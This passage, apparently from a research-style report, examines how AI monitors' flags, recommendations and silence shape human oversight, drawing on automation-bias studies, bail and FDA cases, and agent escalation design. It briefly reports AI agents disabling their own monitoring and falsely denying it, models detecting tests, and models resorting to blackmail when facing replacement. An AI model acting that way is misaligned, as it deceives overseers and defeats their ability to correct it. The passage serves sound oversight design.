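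The missing marks probably don't explain all of this gap. The researchers ran the second group only after the first group's poor results surprised them, so they could not assign readers to groups at random. The readers with the software also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when the software had marked the cancer correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance accounts for nine points in each row, as it might for the correctly marked cancers, the missing marks explain about 12 to 16 points of the gap for unmarked cancers.

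Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or may see something suspicious but decide not to recall the woman because the software has not marked it. The second possibility is more worrying for oversight, because telling people to look harder would not help. An engineer who wonders about a table called `refunds_quarterly` may likewise decide that it doesn't matter because the monitor did not flag it.

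Readers were also poor at noticing that the software had got worse. It had missed about 30% of the cancers in the earlier trial and missed two-thirds in this one. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the share of missed cancers had not changed, and five found the marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

The earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found no significant effect of the software on how often readers correctly judged cancers or healthy women. An average can therefore hide a large drop in accuracy on one kind of case, especially if that kind is rare.

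Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, suggest that the marks software draws on a mammogram may worsen over-reliance by capturing the reader's attention. They studied a message beside the image as an alternative. A monitor that highlights one line of a long script could similarly draw the engineer's attention away from the rest.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a newer experiment, tested a stated verdict instead of a missing mark. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

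| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made without the suggestion. Still, they suggest that having a monitor send a message for every command would not solve the problem, because people may follow a wrong "no concern" message.

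### More help and harder falls

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two others examined the same trade-off by combining 18 studies that compared greater and lesser degrees of automation, across many kinds of automation. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, people generally performed better with more automation when it worked, and worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

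The loss was greatest where automation moved from analysing the situation to choosing an action, which is roughly the line between a flag and a recommendation. The researchers think that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation and are better prepared to take over.

This supports flags less strongly than it appears to, because the evidence for a sharp drop at that line is thin. Only six of the 18 studies compared automation on both sides of the line. Judging from the results listed for each study, only two of those six appear to have measured how well people did the work by hand after the automation broke down. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment was among the six but contributed only to the results for working automation. A breakdown is also usually obvious, whereas an engineer may never learn that a monitor has missed something. The participants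 were students in 14 of the 18 studies.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They found no support for it, and by their measure operators understood the situation better with more automation. They had earlier argued that complex systems are essentially unpredictable and doubted whether experimental results could predict performance in them at all.

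Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that guided the operators kept working, so it may well have helped them deal with the valve. They also argued that the study had too few crews to rule out an effect, and that the operators' ratings suggested they felt less involved when more was automated. They accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to real workplaces.

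The objection about the valve matters for AI monitors. A monitor that correctly reports an agent's failure is likely to help the engineer, however much of the work the monitor does. The potential harm comes when the monitor itself fails, so an experiment can detect it only by including such failures.

### Physicians with chatbots, and the loss of skill

In recent trials, researchers have planted such failures in the advice of language models. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers had inserted errors into one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group.

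The trial shows that trained physicians don't reliably catch a language model's mistakes. But both groups received advice, so the gap between them combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group without any advice would have shown how large each effect was.

Using a monitor could also make people worse at finding problems without it. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

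The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. But the study was observational, and the patients, the workload or the choice of which colonoscopies to do without AI may have changed at the same time. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost skill, which would take practice to restore, or had become used to waiting for the AI to flag something, a habit they might break quickly.

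The more problems an overseer would catch alone, the more they could miss by relying on the monitor. The hired testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands when they had no warning, so even total complacency could not have reduced their detection much. It could reduce detection more among engineers who know their own database well, so their independent checks are the ones worth protecting.

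### When the overseer is also an AI

A monitor's message may go to a language model before, or instead of, a person. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how language models treat such messages when auditing code. The study used pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw repaired. Each model also received notes from a code-analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified.

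A false assurance claimed that the flawed function contained the safety check it lacked. For example, a note might say that line 12 made sure a number was not negative, when line 12 didn't do that. A false alarm claimed that the repaired function still lacked its check. The models could disprove both by reading the code.

With false assurances, the model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flawed functions, compared with 75% when it had true notes about the same parts of the code. Four of seven models in a later test also did significantly worse, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

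Most of the models checked alarms but accepted assurances. Deepseek-chat, for example, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. The students in the prescribing experiment, by contrast, usually gave up a safe medicine after a false alert.

The true notes usually warned of the flaw, so the drop after a false assurance could come from the wrong claim, the loss of a correct warning, or both. True notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions by about six points compared with no notes. That gain was not statistically significant, but the lost warning could account for about half of the model's 11-point drop.

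One of Liu and Gao's variations comes close to testing silence, though they did not design it for that. They deleted the assurances and left the risky operation in the notes with no concern beside it. Deepseek-chat did no better than it had with the false assurance. The missing concern may have acted as an assurance almost as strong as the false one, or the loss of the warning may have mattered more than the false assurance did.

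Deepseek-chat could usually disprove the false assurances, but in an ordinary audit it often didn't try to. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Telling a model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first test, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which was not a significant gain. A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and the audit then received the results, including a list of the claims the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection with false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing detection when the notes were true. A second model improved by six points, which could be due to chance.

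Showing the refuted claims helped more than hiding them. An AI overseer in the database example should therefore have a separate step to test the claim "No program uses this table", and should then see that the claim failed the test.

### Checking what the monitor did not flag

Attempts to reduce automation bias have had little success so far. Lyell and colleagues mention training people about the bias, exposing them to the automation's failures and prompting them to verify its output. A company may do better to start by measuring what its monitor and overseers miss.

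The company can measure this with planted tests. It shows an engineer a harmful command that it has set the monitor to ignore, and makes sure the command can't run. It also has to show the same commands to engineers working without the monitor, as the prescribing experiment did with its dangerous drugs, because engineers who miss a command with the monitor might have missed it anyway. If engineers stop 40% of the commands without the monitor and 15% with it, the monitor has reduced their independent detection by 25 percentage points.

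Planted tests may also encourage people to look. When only one unflagged action in 9,500 is harmful, an engineer who checks conscientiously can go for weeks without finding anything, while one planted command in every 200 gives them something to find. But Alberdi and colleagues suspect that film readers adjust to how many cancers they expect. If engineers do the same, frequent tests would make them seem more vigilant than they are in normal work. Tests of an AI overseer have a further problem, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

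Planted tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Random audits of unflagged work can uncover others, but slowly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that agents take 10,000 actions a day and the monitor misses one harmful action each day. A colleague who audits 200 unflagged actions a day at random will find a missed harm about once every 47 days. Even 3,000 audits in a row without a problem would show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about one unflagged action in 1,000 is harmful, which is the same as the rate among all actions before the monitor checked them.

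Auditors find more missed harms if they concentrate on actions that could do serious damage. Suppose half of the missed harms are among the 500 unflagged actions each day that delete or overwrite data. If the colleague audits 200 of those instead, they will find a missed harm about every five days. They should still audit a few of the others, in case the company is wrong about which actions are dangerous.

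The auditor should also not know which actions the monitor flagged, or they too could assume that unflagged actions are fine. To test the auditor, the company can mix in some actions that the monitor correctly flagged, with the flags removed. If the auditor misses many of these, a clean audit is weak evidence that the monitor caught everything.

The third remedy is for the monitor to state what it did not check. For the refund records, it could report "No reads in the past 30 days. Earlier logs not checked." The engineer would then know that the table might still be used once a quarter, and where to look. Readers may have dismissed their own suspicions because a mark was missing, and this remedy addresses that by showing when the monitor could not have found the problem.

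There is less reason to expect it to make an inattentive engineer start looking. If the same sentence appears under every command, people will soon stop reading it, as clinicians do with repeated alerts. The monitor could save it for cases where the gap matters, such as an irreversible deletion of a table older than the log. The monitor should also be careful about listing passed checks, because a long list, or a green tick like Penda's, may lead an overseer to think there is nothing left to find.

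## How a recommendation affects information, incentives and blame

Even when the monitor finds the problem and the engineer reads the message, a recommendation can lead the engineer to decide differently than the monitor's probability would. The recommendation may leave out how sure the monitor is, and it may change what happens to the engineer if they turn out to be wrong.

### What an ideal overseer needs to know

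Start with an engineer who makes no errors of reasoning. Like a monitor that blocks commands, they should weigh the cost of blocking a harmless command (C_b) against the cost of allowing a harmful one (C_h), and block when the probability of harm is greater than

C_b / (C_b + C_h).

If a delayed cleanup costs 1 and lost data costs 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose the monitor puts the probability of harm from deleting `orders_archive` at 30%, and therefore recommends blocking the command. The engineer knows, but the monitor doesn't, that the head of finance authorised the deletion this morning. If such authorisations are 20 times as common for harmless deletions as for harmful ones, the engineer should divide the odds of harm by 20. Odds of 30 to 70 become 1.5 to 70, a probability of about 2.1%. That is below the threshold, so the engineer should allow the command.

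If the monitor's estimate had been 99%, the same knowledge would have cut the odds of harm only from 99:1 to about 5:1, or a probability of 83%, and the engineer should still block the command.

"Block this command" is a sensible recommendation whether the chance that the command is harmful is 30% or 99%, so an engineer who reads only those words can't tell how likely harm is. A flag with no further detail has the same problem. The two wordings in the hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues also contained the same information, so a preference for flags can't be justified by saying they are more informative.

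Leaving out the monitor's estimate can matter a lot. Suppose half of its recommendations to block come from estimates of a 30% chance that the deletion is harmful, and half from estimates of 99%. The next table covers 1,000 of these recommendations where the engineer knows that someone authorised the deletion. About 923 of them come from 30% estimates, because authorisation is much rarer when a deletion is harmful.

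| What the engineer does | Harmful commands allowed | Harmless commands blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 917 | 917 |
| Overrides every recommendation | 83 | 0 | 833 |
| Sees the probability and applies the 9% threshold | 19 | 13 | 207 |

*Total costs use unrounded figures.*

If the engineer can't see the probability, the best policy is to override every recommendation, because the average risk is 8%. Seeing the probability reduces the expected loss by three-quarters.

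This benefit depends on the engineer knowing something the monitor doesn't. An engineer who knows nothing extra and weighs the consequences the same way would make the same decision with or without the number. The number also has to be calibrated. If the monitor reports 99% when the true figure is 60%, the engineer will block an authorised deletion whose real risk is only about 7%. People also reason imperfectly. In the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, people did worse when given a wrong verdict with a confidence score than when given no help.

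A recommendation also depends on the monitor's values for C_b and C_h. Suppose the database is running out of space, so that a needless delay costs 5 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 5/15, or 33%, so the engineer should allow a command with a 30% risk even if nobody has authorised it. The engineer can work this out after seeing "30%", but would have to guess the monitor's costs after seeing only "Block this command".

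### When going against advice makes a mistake worse

So far the engineer has cared only about whether the decision was right. The mathematical model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) includes an extra penalty for a person who goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. For example, a doctor who skips a test may face harder questions about a missed illness if an algorithm had recommended the test.

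If the penalty for wrongly allowing a command against advice is D, the engineer's threshold for blocking falls to

C_b / (C_b + C_h + D).

With costs of 1 and 10, a penalty of 10 lowers the threshold from 9% to 4.8%. A penalty of 40 lowers it to just under 2%. The engineer would then block the authorised deletion, even though they know the risk is only 2.1% and allowing it would be better for the company.

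An engineer may also face a penalty for blocking a command that the monitor approved, which would raise the threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in many settings, because needless caution is hard to detect. Nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

The penalty can exist even if nobody else reviews the decision. Psychologists have found that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people measure losses against what would have happened if they had followed the advice. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the penalty equals the original loss from the mistake. In the database example, that again gives a threshold of 4.8%.

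A recommendation that people interpret correctly can't make their decisions worse on average if they face no penalty for going against it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with such a penalty, a recommendation can be worse than none, because people stop using what they know.

One of their examples, adapted to the database, shows how this happens. The monitor and the engineer each have one clue, a random number between 0 and 1, and the deletion is harmful if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Working alone, either would be wrong 25% of the time. In the middle column below, the monitor recommends "refuse" if its number is above a half and "run" otherwise. In the last column, it reports "unsure" whenever its number is in the middle third.

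| Penalty for a mistake made against advice | Wrong decisions if the monitor always recommends | Wrong decisions if it can report "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Twice the cost of the mistake | 15.6% | 9.7% |
| So large that the engineer always obeys | 25% | 13.9% |

*Calculated from the example in the paper, with equal costs and the same penalty in both directions.*

With no penalty, combining the two clues halves the error rate, from 25% to 12.5%. With an overwhelming penalty, the engineer contributes nothing and the error rate returns to 25%. Under that penalty, if the engineer's clue had been better than the monitor's, the company would have done better without a monitor.

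### Withholding advice in doubtful cases

McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that an algorithm should sometimes hold back its recommendation. In the table, this helps because the engineer learns from "unsure" that the monitor's number is in the middle, and can also act on their own clue without fear of the penalty. The benefit grows from about 4 percentage points with no penalty to 11 with the largest one. They also prove that if "unsure" carries no penalty and its limits are well chosen, a person and an algorithm together can do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

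A designer can also have the monitor make the more intimidating recommendation less often. If engineers are too afraid to go against "refuse", the designer should raise the probability of harm at which the monitor recommends refusing.

Showing a probability doesn't completely remove the problem. An engineer who sees "85%" may treat it as an instruction to refuse and expect the same blame for ignoring it as for ignoring a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding middling scores can help even here, although this discards information. If the person already sees the score and feels no such pressure, an explicit recommendation adds no information and can only distort the decision.

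The model has not been tested experimentally on real overseers, and two of its assumptions matter for monitors. First, it assumes that people understand what a missing recommendation means. The mammogram readers who saw no marks seem to have found that reassuring, so a monitor should report "unsure" in doubtful cases instead of sending nothing. Second, it assumes that the person and the company agree on how serious each kind of mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that a penalty may improve decisions when the person and the company disagree. An engineer who approves commands too readily, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, might make better decisions if there were a penalty for ignoring a warning.

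### Bail decisions in Kentucky

The effect of a recommendation is hard to isolate because algorithms usually provide predictions and recommendations together. Kentucky introduced them at different times, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could estimate the effect of the recommendation separately.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer calculated a score from 0 to 24 for the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The officer then phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The judge could hear whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the exact score. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money for release when the risk was low or moderate. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge could depart from the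 recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The risk levels were already available, so we would expect the recommendation to have no effect if it only conveyed information. If it also protected judges from blame when a release went badly, we would expect them to waive money bail more often.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding some minor offences because the same law required police to stop arresting people for them. Before the law, judges waived money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases.

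The recommendation may not explain the whole rise, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, something that had been optional. Albright therefore compared cases with almost the same scores on either side of the boundaries between levels.

| Boundary | Extra share who avoided money bail just below it, before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high, where the recommendation stopped | 6.5 percentage points | 12.7 points |
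| Low and moderate, where the recommendation did not change | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper boundary, judges already treated "moderate" defendants more leniently than "high" ones, partly because fewer of them had earlier felony convictions. The gap grew by 6.2 percentage points when the recommendation was introduced. At the lower boundary, the gap before judges had to use the levels was already about 80% as large as it later became, which suggests that they had used the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only about 16% of defendants just above the upper boundary avoided it, so this was an increase of 30 to 40%.

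Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge would learn almost nothing from hearing that such a person was low-risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

This is good evidence that a recommendation can influence people beyond the information it contains, but weaker evidence that they follow it to avoid blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made it, or because departing from it meant giving a reason. Albright says only that the results are consistent with reduced liability. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the upper boundary is imprecise. An AI monitor lacks a legislature's authority, although a company could give it some authority by telling engineers to follow its recommendations unless they have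 a good reason not to.

A recommendation can also reflect its designer's values, as Kentucky's did. The state recommended waiving money bail for defendants who scored below 14, about 90% of them, but judges had previously waived it for only 32% of all defendants. Matching the judges' practice would have meant a cut-off of 4. The scores could have supported either cut-off. By choosing 14, the state took a different view from the judges about how bad it is to demand money from someone who would have come to court anyway.

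Even after the increase from 31% to about 46%, judges still went against the recommendation in roughly half of the cases. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This doesn't contradict Albright's result, because some defendants could have paid the money and gone home, and waiving it for them would not have changed how many people were in jail.

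### Who takes the blame

A recommendation can reduce blame for people who follow it and increase blame for people who don't. Albright mentions New York judges who said they released people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man whose bail had been low committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

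*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. A specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Some physicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* had the same worry about going against advice.

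The tool in the thyroid example only flags a problem, so avoiding recommendations won't protect overseers from blame. But the penalty is probably smaller for a flag, because the person has more ways to respond to it. An engineer who reads "This command risks destroying data that is still in use" and makes a backup before running the command can say they took the warning seriously, but if the message was "Refuse this command", running it plainly goes against the monitor, even with a backup.

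A company's logs can make engineers tend to refuse commands whenever the monitor objects. If an engineer approves a command against the monitor's advice and it destroys data, the log records who approved it, but probably nobody will investigate if the engineer refuses a harmless command. Refusing does little harm if the command can wait, but it makes no use of what the engineers know about the deletion. A message such as "No concerns found" can have the opposite effect. Like the recommendation in Kentucky, it gives engineers an excuse if something goes wrong, so they may approve commands they would otherwise have questioned.

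The company can weaken this effect by judging an override on what the engineer knew at the time. This is difficult because, as McLaughlin and Spiess note, knowing about a bad outcome may bias a reviewer's opinion of the reasoning behind the decision. It helps if reviewers read the engineer's reasons before learning the outcome. They should also examine a sample of the decisions in which the engineer followed the monitor. If they examine only overrides, following the monitor will always be the safest choice for the engineer, even if it damages the data.

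The law scholar W. Nicholson Price II would reduce the overseer's responsibility instead. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price argues that the present system makes clinicians the last defence against AI errors, although most lack the time or expertise for this. In the short term, he wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited oversight duties, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants developers to test medical AI in conditions where clinicians provide little oversight, and experts to audit random samples of its work. This would shift more of the responsibility to the people who build and test the system. His position is close to the case for automatic blocking.

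### How US regulators treat a single recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide when software that advises clinicians counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria, two of which concern advice. The software has to support the clinician or provide recommendations, and the clinician has to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

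The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software could qualify if it gave clinicians a list of options, even a ranked one, but not if it gave a specific output or directive. The FDA reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. It revised this guidance on 6 January 2026, then replaced the revision on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

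| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of treatment options | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| One recommended treatment | Not exempt | Not exempt, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Estimate of a patient's long-term heart risk | Not exempt | Same leniency as for one recommended treatment |
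| Advice for urgent decisions | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Stated causes of automation bias | Single answers and urgency | Urgency |

The FDA's 2022 guidance did not separate flags from recommendations. A warning about two drugs that interact could be exempt, but a risk score or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease could not. The FDA counted a risk score as a specific output, like an instruction to give a particular treatment. For an ideal overseer, a score is very different from an instruction because it leaves the reader to weigh the consequences of acting on it. The FDA was more concerned that people would accept a single answer and stop thinking.

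*What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that the main criticism of the old rule was that it made developers invent choices even where medical guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. The evidence for lists is also mixed. Physicians in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues did no better with two or three options than with a single recommendation, and people who saw two answers from GPT-5-mini tended to settle on the first.

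The change in 2026 is smaller than it may appear. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that, under both versions of the guidance, software fails the criterion on recommendations if it provides a specific output or directive. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law or explained how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The guidance is not binding, so developers have a statement of what the FDA intends to do, not a legal exemption.

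The FDA has kept its stricter treatment of urgent decisions but changed the reason. In 2022 it held that software for urgent decisions failed both criteria. In 2026 it relies only on the second, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The new leniency can therefore apply to software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but not for back pain after an accident. It can also apply to a tool that predicts heart trouble at some point in the future, but not within 24 hours.

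Software that makes urgent recommendations falls outside the FDA's exemption, but it is still legal if it meets the rules for devices. Regulating this software rather than banning it fits the evidence from pilots, who may need an instruction most when they have the least time to check it. By the same reasoning, a company whose engineers have four seconds to read a recommendation should test the monitor more thoroughly than one whose engineers have an hour.

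### The power to override in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't favour lists over single recommendations. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Article 14 would therefore cover the ranking software that Susan uses in Zeiser's example, but usually not a monitor for database commands.

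Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for a person's decision. Because this wording includes information, the concern applies to flags and evidence displays as well as advice.

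The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so a company relying on Article 14 should check which date is in force.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions despite knowing that their aid could fail. Overseers also need facts to judge the output by. Punzi and colleagues warn that a company that builds recruitment software on another company's model may not get the technical information it needs, which makes meaningful oversight harder for the employer using the software.

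Being allowed to override a recommendation also doesn't protect people from blame for doing so. If Susan hires someone the software ranked low and that person does badly, she will have to explain why she ignored the ranking, whereas she can cite the ranking in her defense if a top-ranked hire does badly. And if she turns away a low-ranked candidate who would have done well, nobody will know. Her power to override will be of little use unless her employer reviews her choices in a way that makes it safe to use.

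## What an agent should say when it escalates

An agent escalates when it pauses and passes a matter to its human overseer, for example by asking the engineer for permission to delete `orders_archive`. If the agent advises the engineer to approve the command, the engineer should give its message less weight than a monitor's message with the same facts and advice. Developers train agents to finish tasks, so the agent has a stake in getting approval.

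### An agent's account of its own work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor, independent of the agent, that reviews the whole course of a session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

The next table uses invented rates to show how much the source of the advice can matter. One deletion in ten is harmful. The monitor advises approval for 95% of harmless deletions and 10% of harmful ones. The agent advises approval for 99% of harmless deletions and 90% of harmful ones. Otherwise, both advise refusal.

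| What the engineer has read | Chance that the deletion is harmful |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Monitor advises approval | 1.2% |
| Agent advises approval | 9.2% |
| Monitor advises refusal | 67% |
| Agent advises refusal | 53% |

The agent here advises approving nearly every deletion, so an engineer learns almost nothing from that advice and can discount it. Advice to refuse is valuable because it is rare, so the engineer can still take the agent's doubts seriously.

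The facts in an agent's account may also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied removing a monitor (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). When Anthropic investigates misbehaviour, it treats even a model's written reasoning cautiously, because the reasoning may not reflect what drove its decision.

A company can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by having ordinary software fill in the facts it can look up, such as the exact command, the access log and the date of the last backup. The agent should add what isn't in the logs, such as what it was trying to achieve and where it was unsure. A monitor needs the same records, because it will repeat the agent's mistakes if it reads only the agent's summary.

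### When to stop and ask

Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely the user is to object, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much of that harm someone could undo. It also depends on whether the person asked would notice the mistake. Leaving aside the risk that the person wrongly refuses, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* × *d* > *A*.

Here *p* is the probability that the action is a mistake, *H* is the irreversible harm, *d* is the chance the person would catch the mistake, and *A* is the burden of asking, including the delay.

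Suppose there is a 2% chance that deleting a table is a mistake, rebuilding it would take 2,000 minutes, and asking an engineer first takes ten. Deleting without asking then leads to 40 minutes of rebuilding on average. If the agent sends a bare permission prompt and the engineer catches 15% of mistakes, about the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, asking saves an average of only six minutes of rebuilding, less than the ten it takes. If a better message raises that share to 60%, asking saves 24 minutes. But if a fresh backup cuts the rebuilding time to 100 minutes, even catching every mistake would save only two minutes on average, and the agent should delete the table without asking.

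Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before such actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. It would miss some cases that matter, though, because an action that is reversible in principle may still be hard to reverse without losses. For example, restoring `orders_archive` from a nine-day-old backup would lose nine days of changes.

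Doubt about what the user wants is a separate reason to ask, and agents already ask for this reason to some extent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

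Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
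| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of Claude's stops was a request for approval, so a message with only "approve" and "refuse" buttons would suit few of its questions. In nearly a third of the interruptions, people supplied context or corrections, and in some of those cases the agent should probably have asked first. The data don't show how many, or whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

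Users have their own views on when to be involved. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies that use Claude Code's automatic checks. One engineer still verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Two others make an exception for anything sent to another person, such as an email or comments on a colleague's code. These exceptions fit the formula, since nobody can unsend an email. But Anthropic published the interviews to promote the product, so they show what satisfied customers prefer, not which rule prevents the most harm.

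### Whom to ask, and what to do while waiting

The person who started the task may not know the answer to the agent's question. The engineer may have the authority to delete `orders_archive`, while only the invoicing team knows whether the old job that reads it still matters. The agent should ask the engineer and name the team that can answer. If the concern is about the engineer's conduct or the agent's, the message should go to someone else. A monitor's report should never pass through the agent it describes.

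The recipient also has to be someone who will act on the message. *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) tested how much this matters, using a fictional scenario from earlier research at Anthropic. In the scenario, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Gomez collected 66,600 samples from ten language models across versions of this scenario.

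| Safeguard | Runs in which the model resorted to blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Escalation channel that guarantees a pause and an independent review | 1.2% |
| The same channel and a compliance bulletin by email | 0.85% |

This very large drop suggests that agents take some harmful actions because they have no acceptable way to object. The guaranteed pause may explain much of the drop, since it removes the deadline that made blackmail useful. An inbox that nobody reads might achieve far less. The scenario is also artificial, and models that recognise a test may behave better in it than they would in real use.

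While the agent waits for an answer, it should not take the action or do anything else that would have the same effect. If it asked about deleting `orders_archive`, for example, it should not empty the table either. It can continue work that doesn't depend on the answer and take protective steps it already has permission for, such as making a backup. It should check the facts again before acting on a late answer. If the engineer approves the deletion four hours after the agent asked, another program may have started using the table.

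The agent should say in its message what will happen if nobody replies. It should not take an irreversible action without a reply. If waiting does harm, it should send the message to a second person after a fixed time.

### What developers ask of their models

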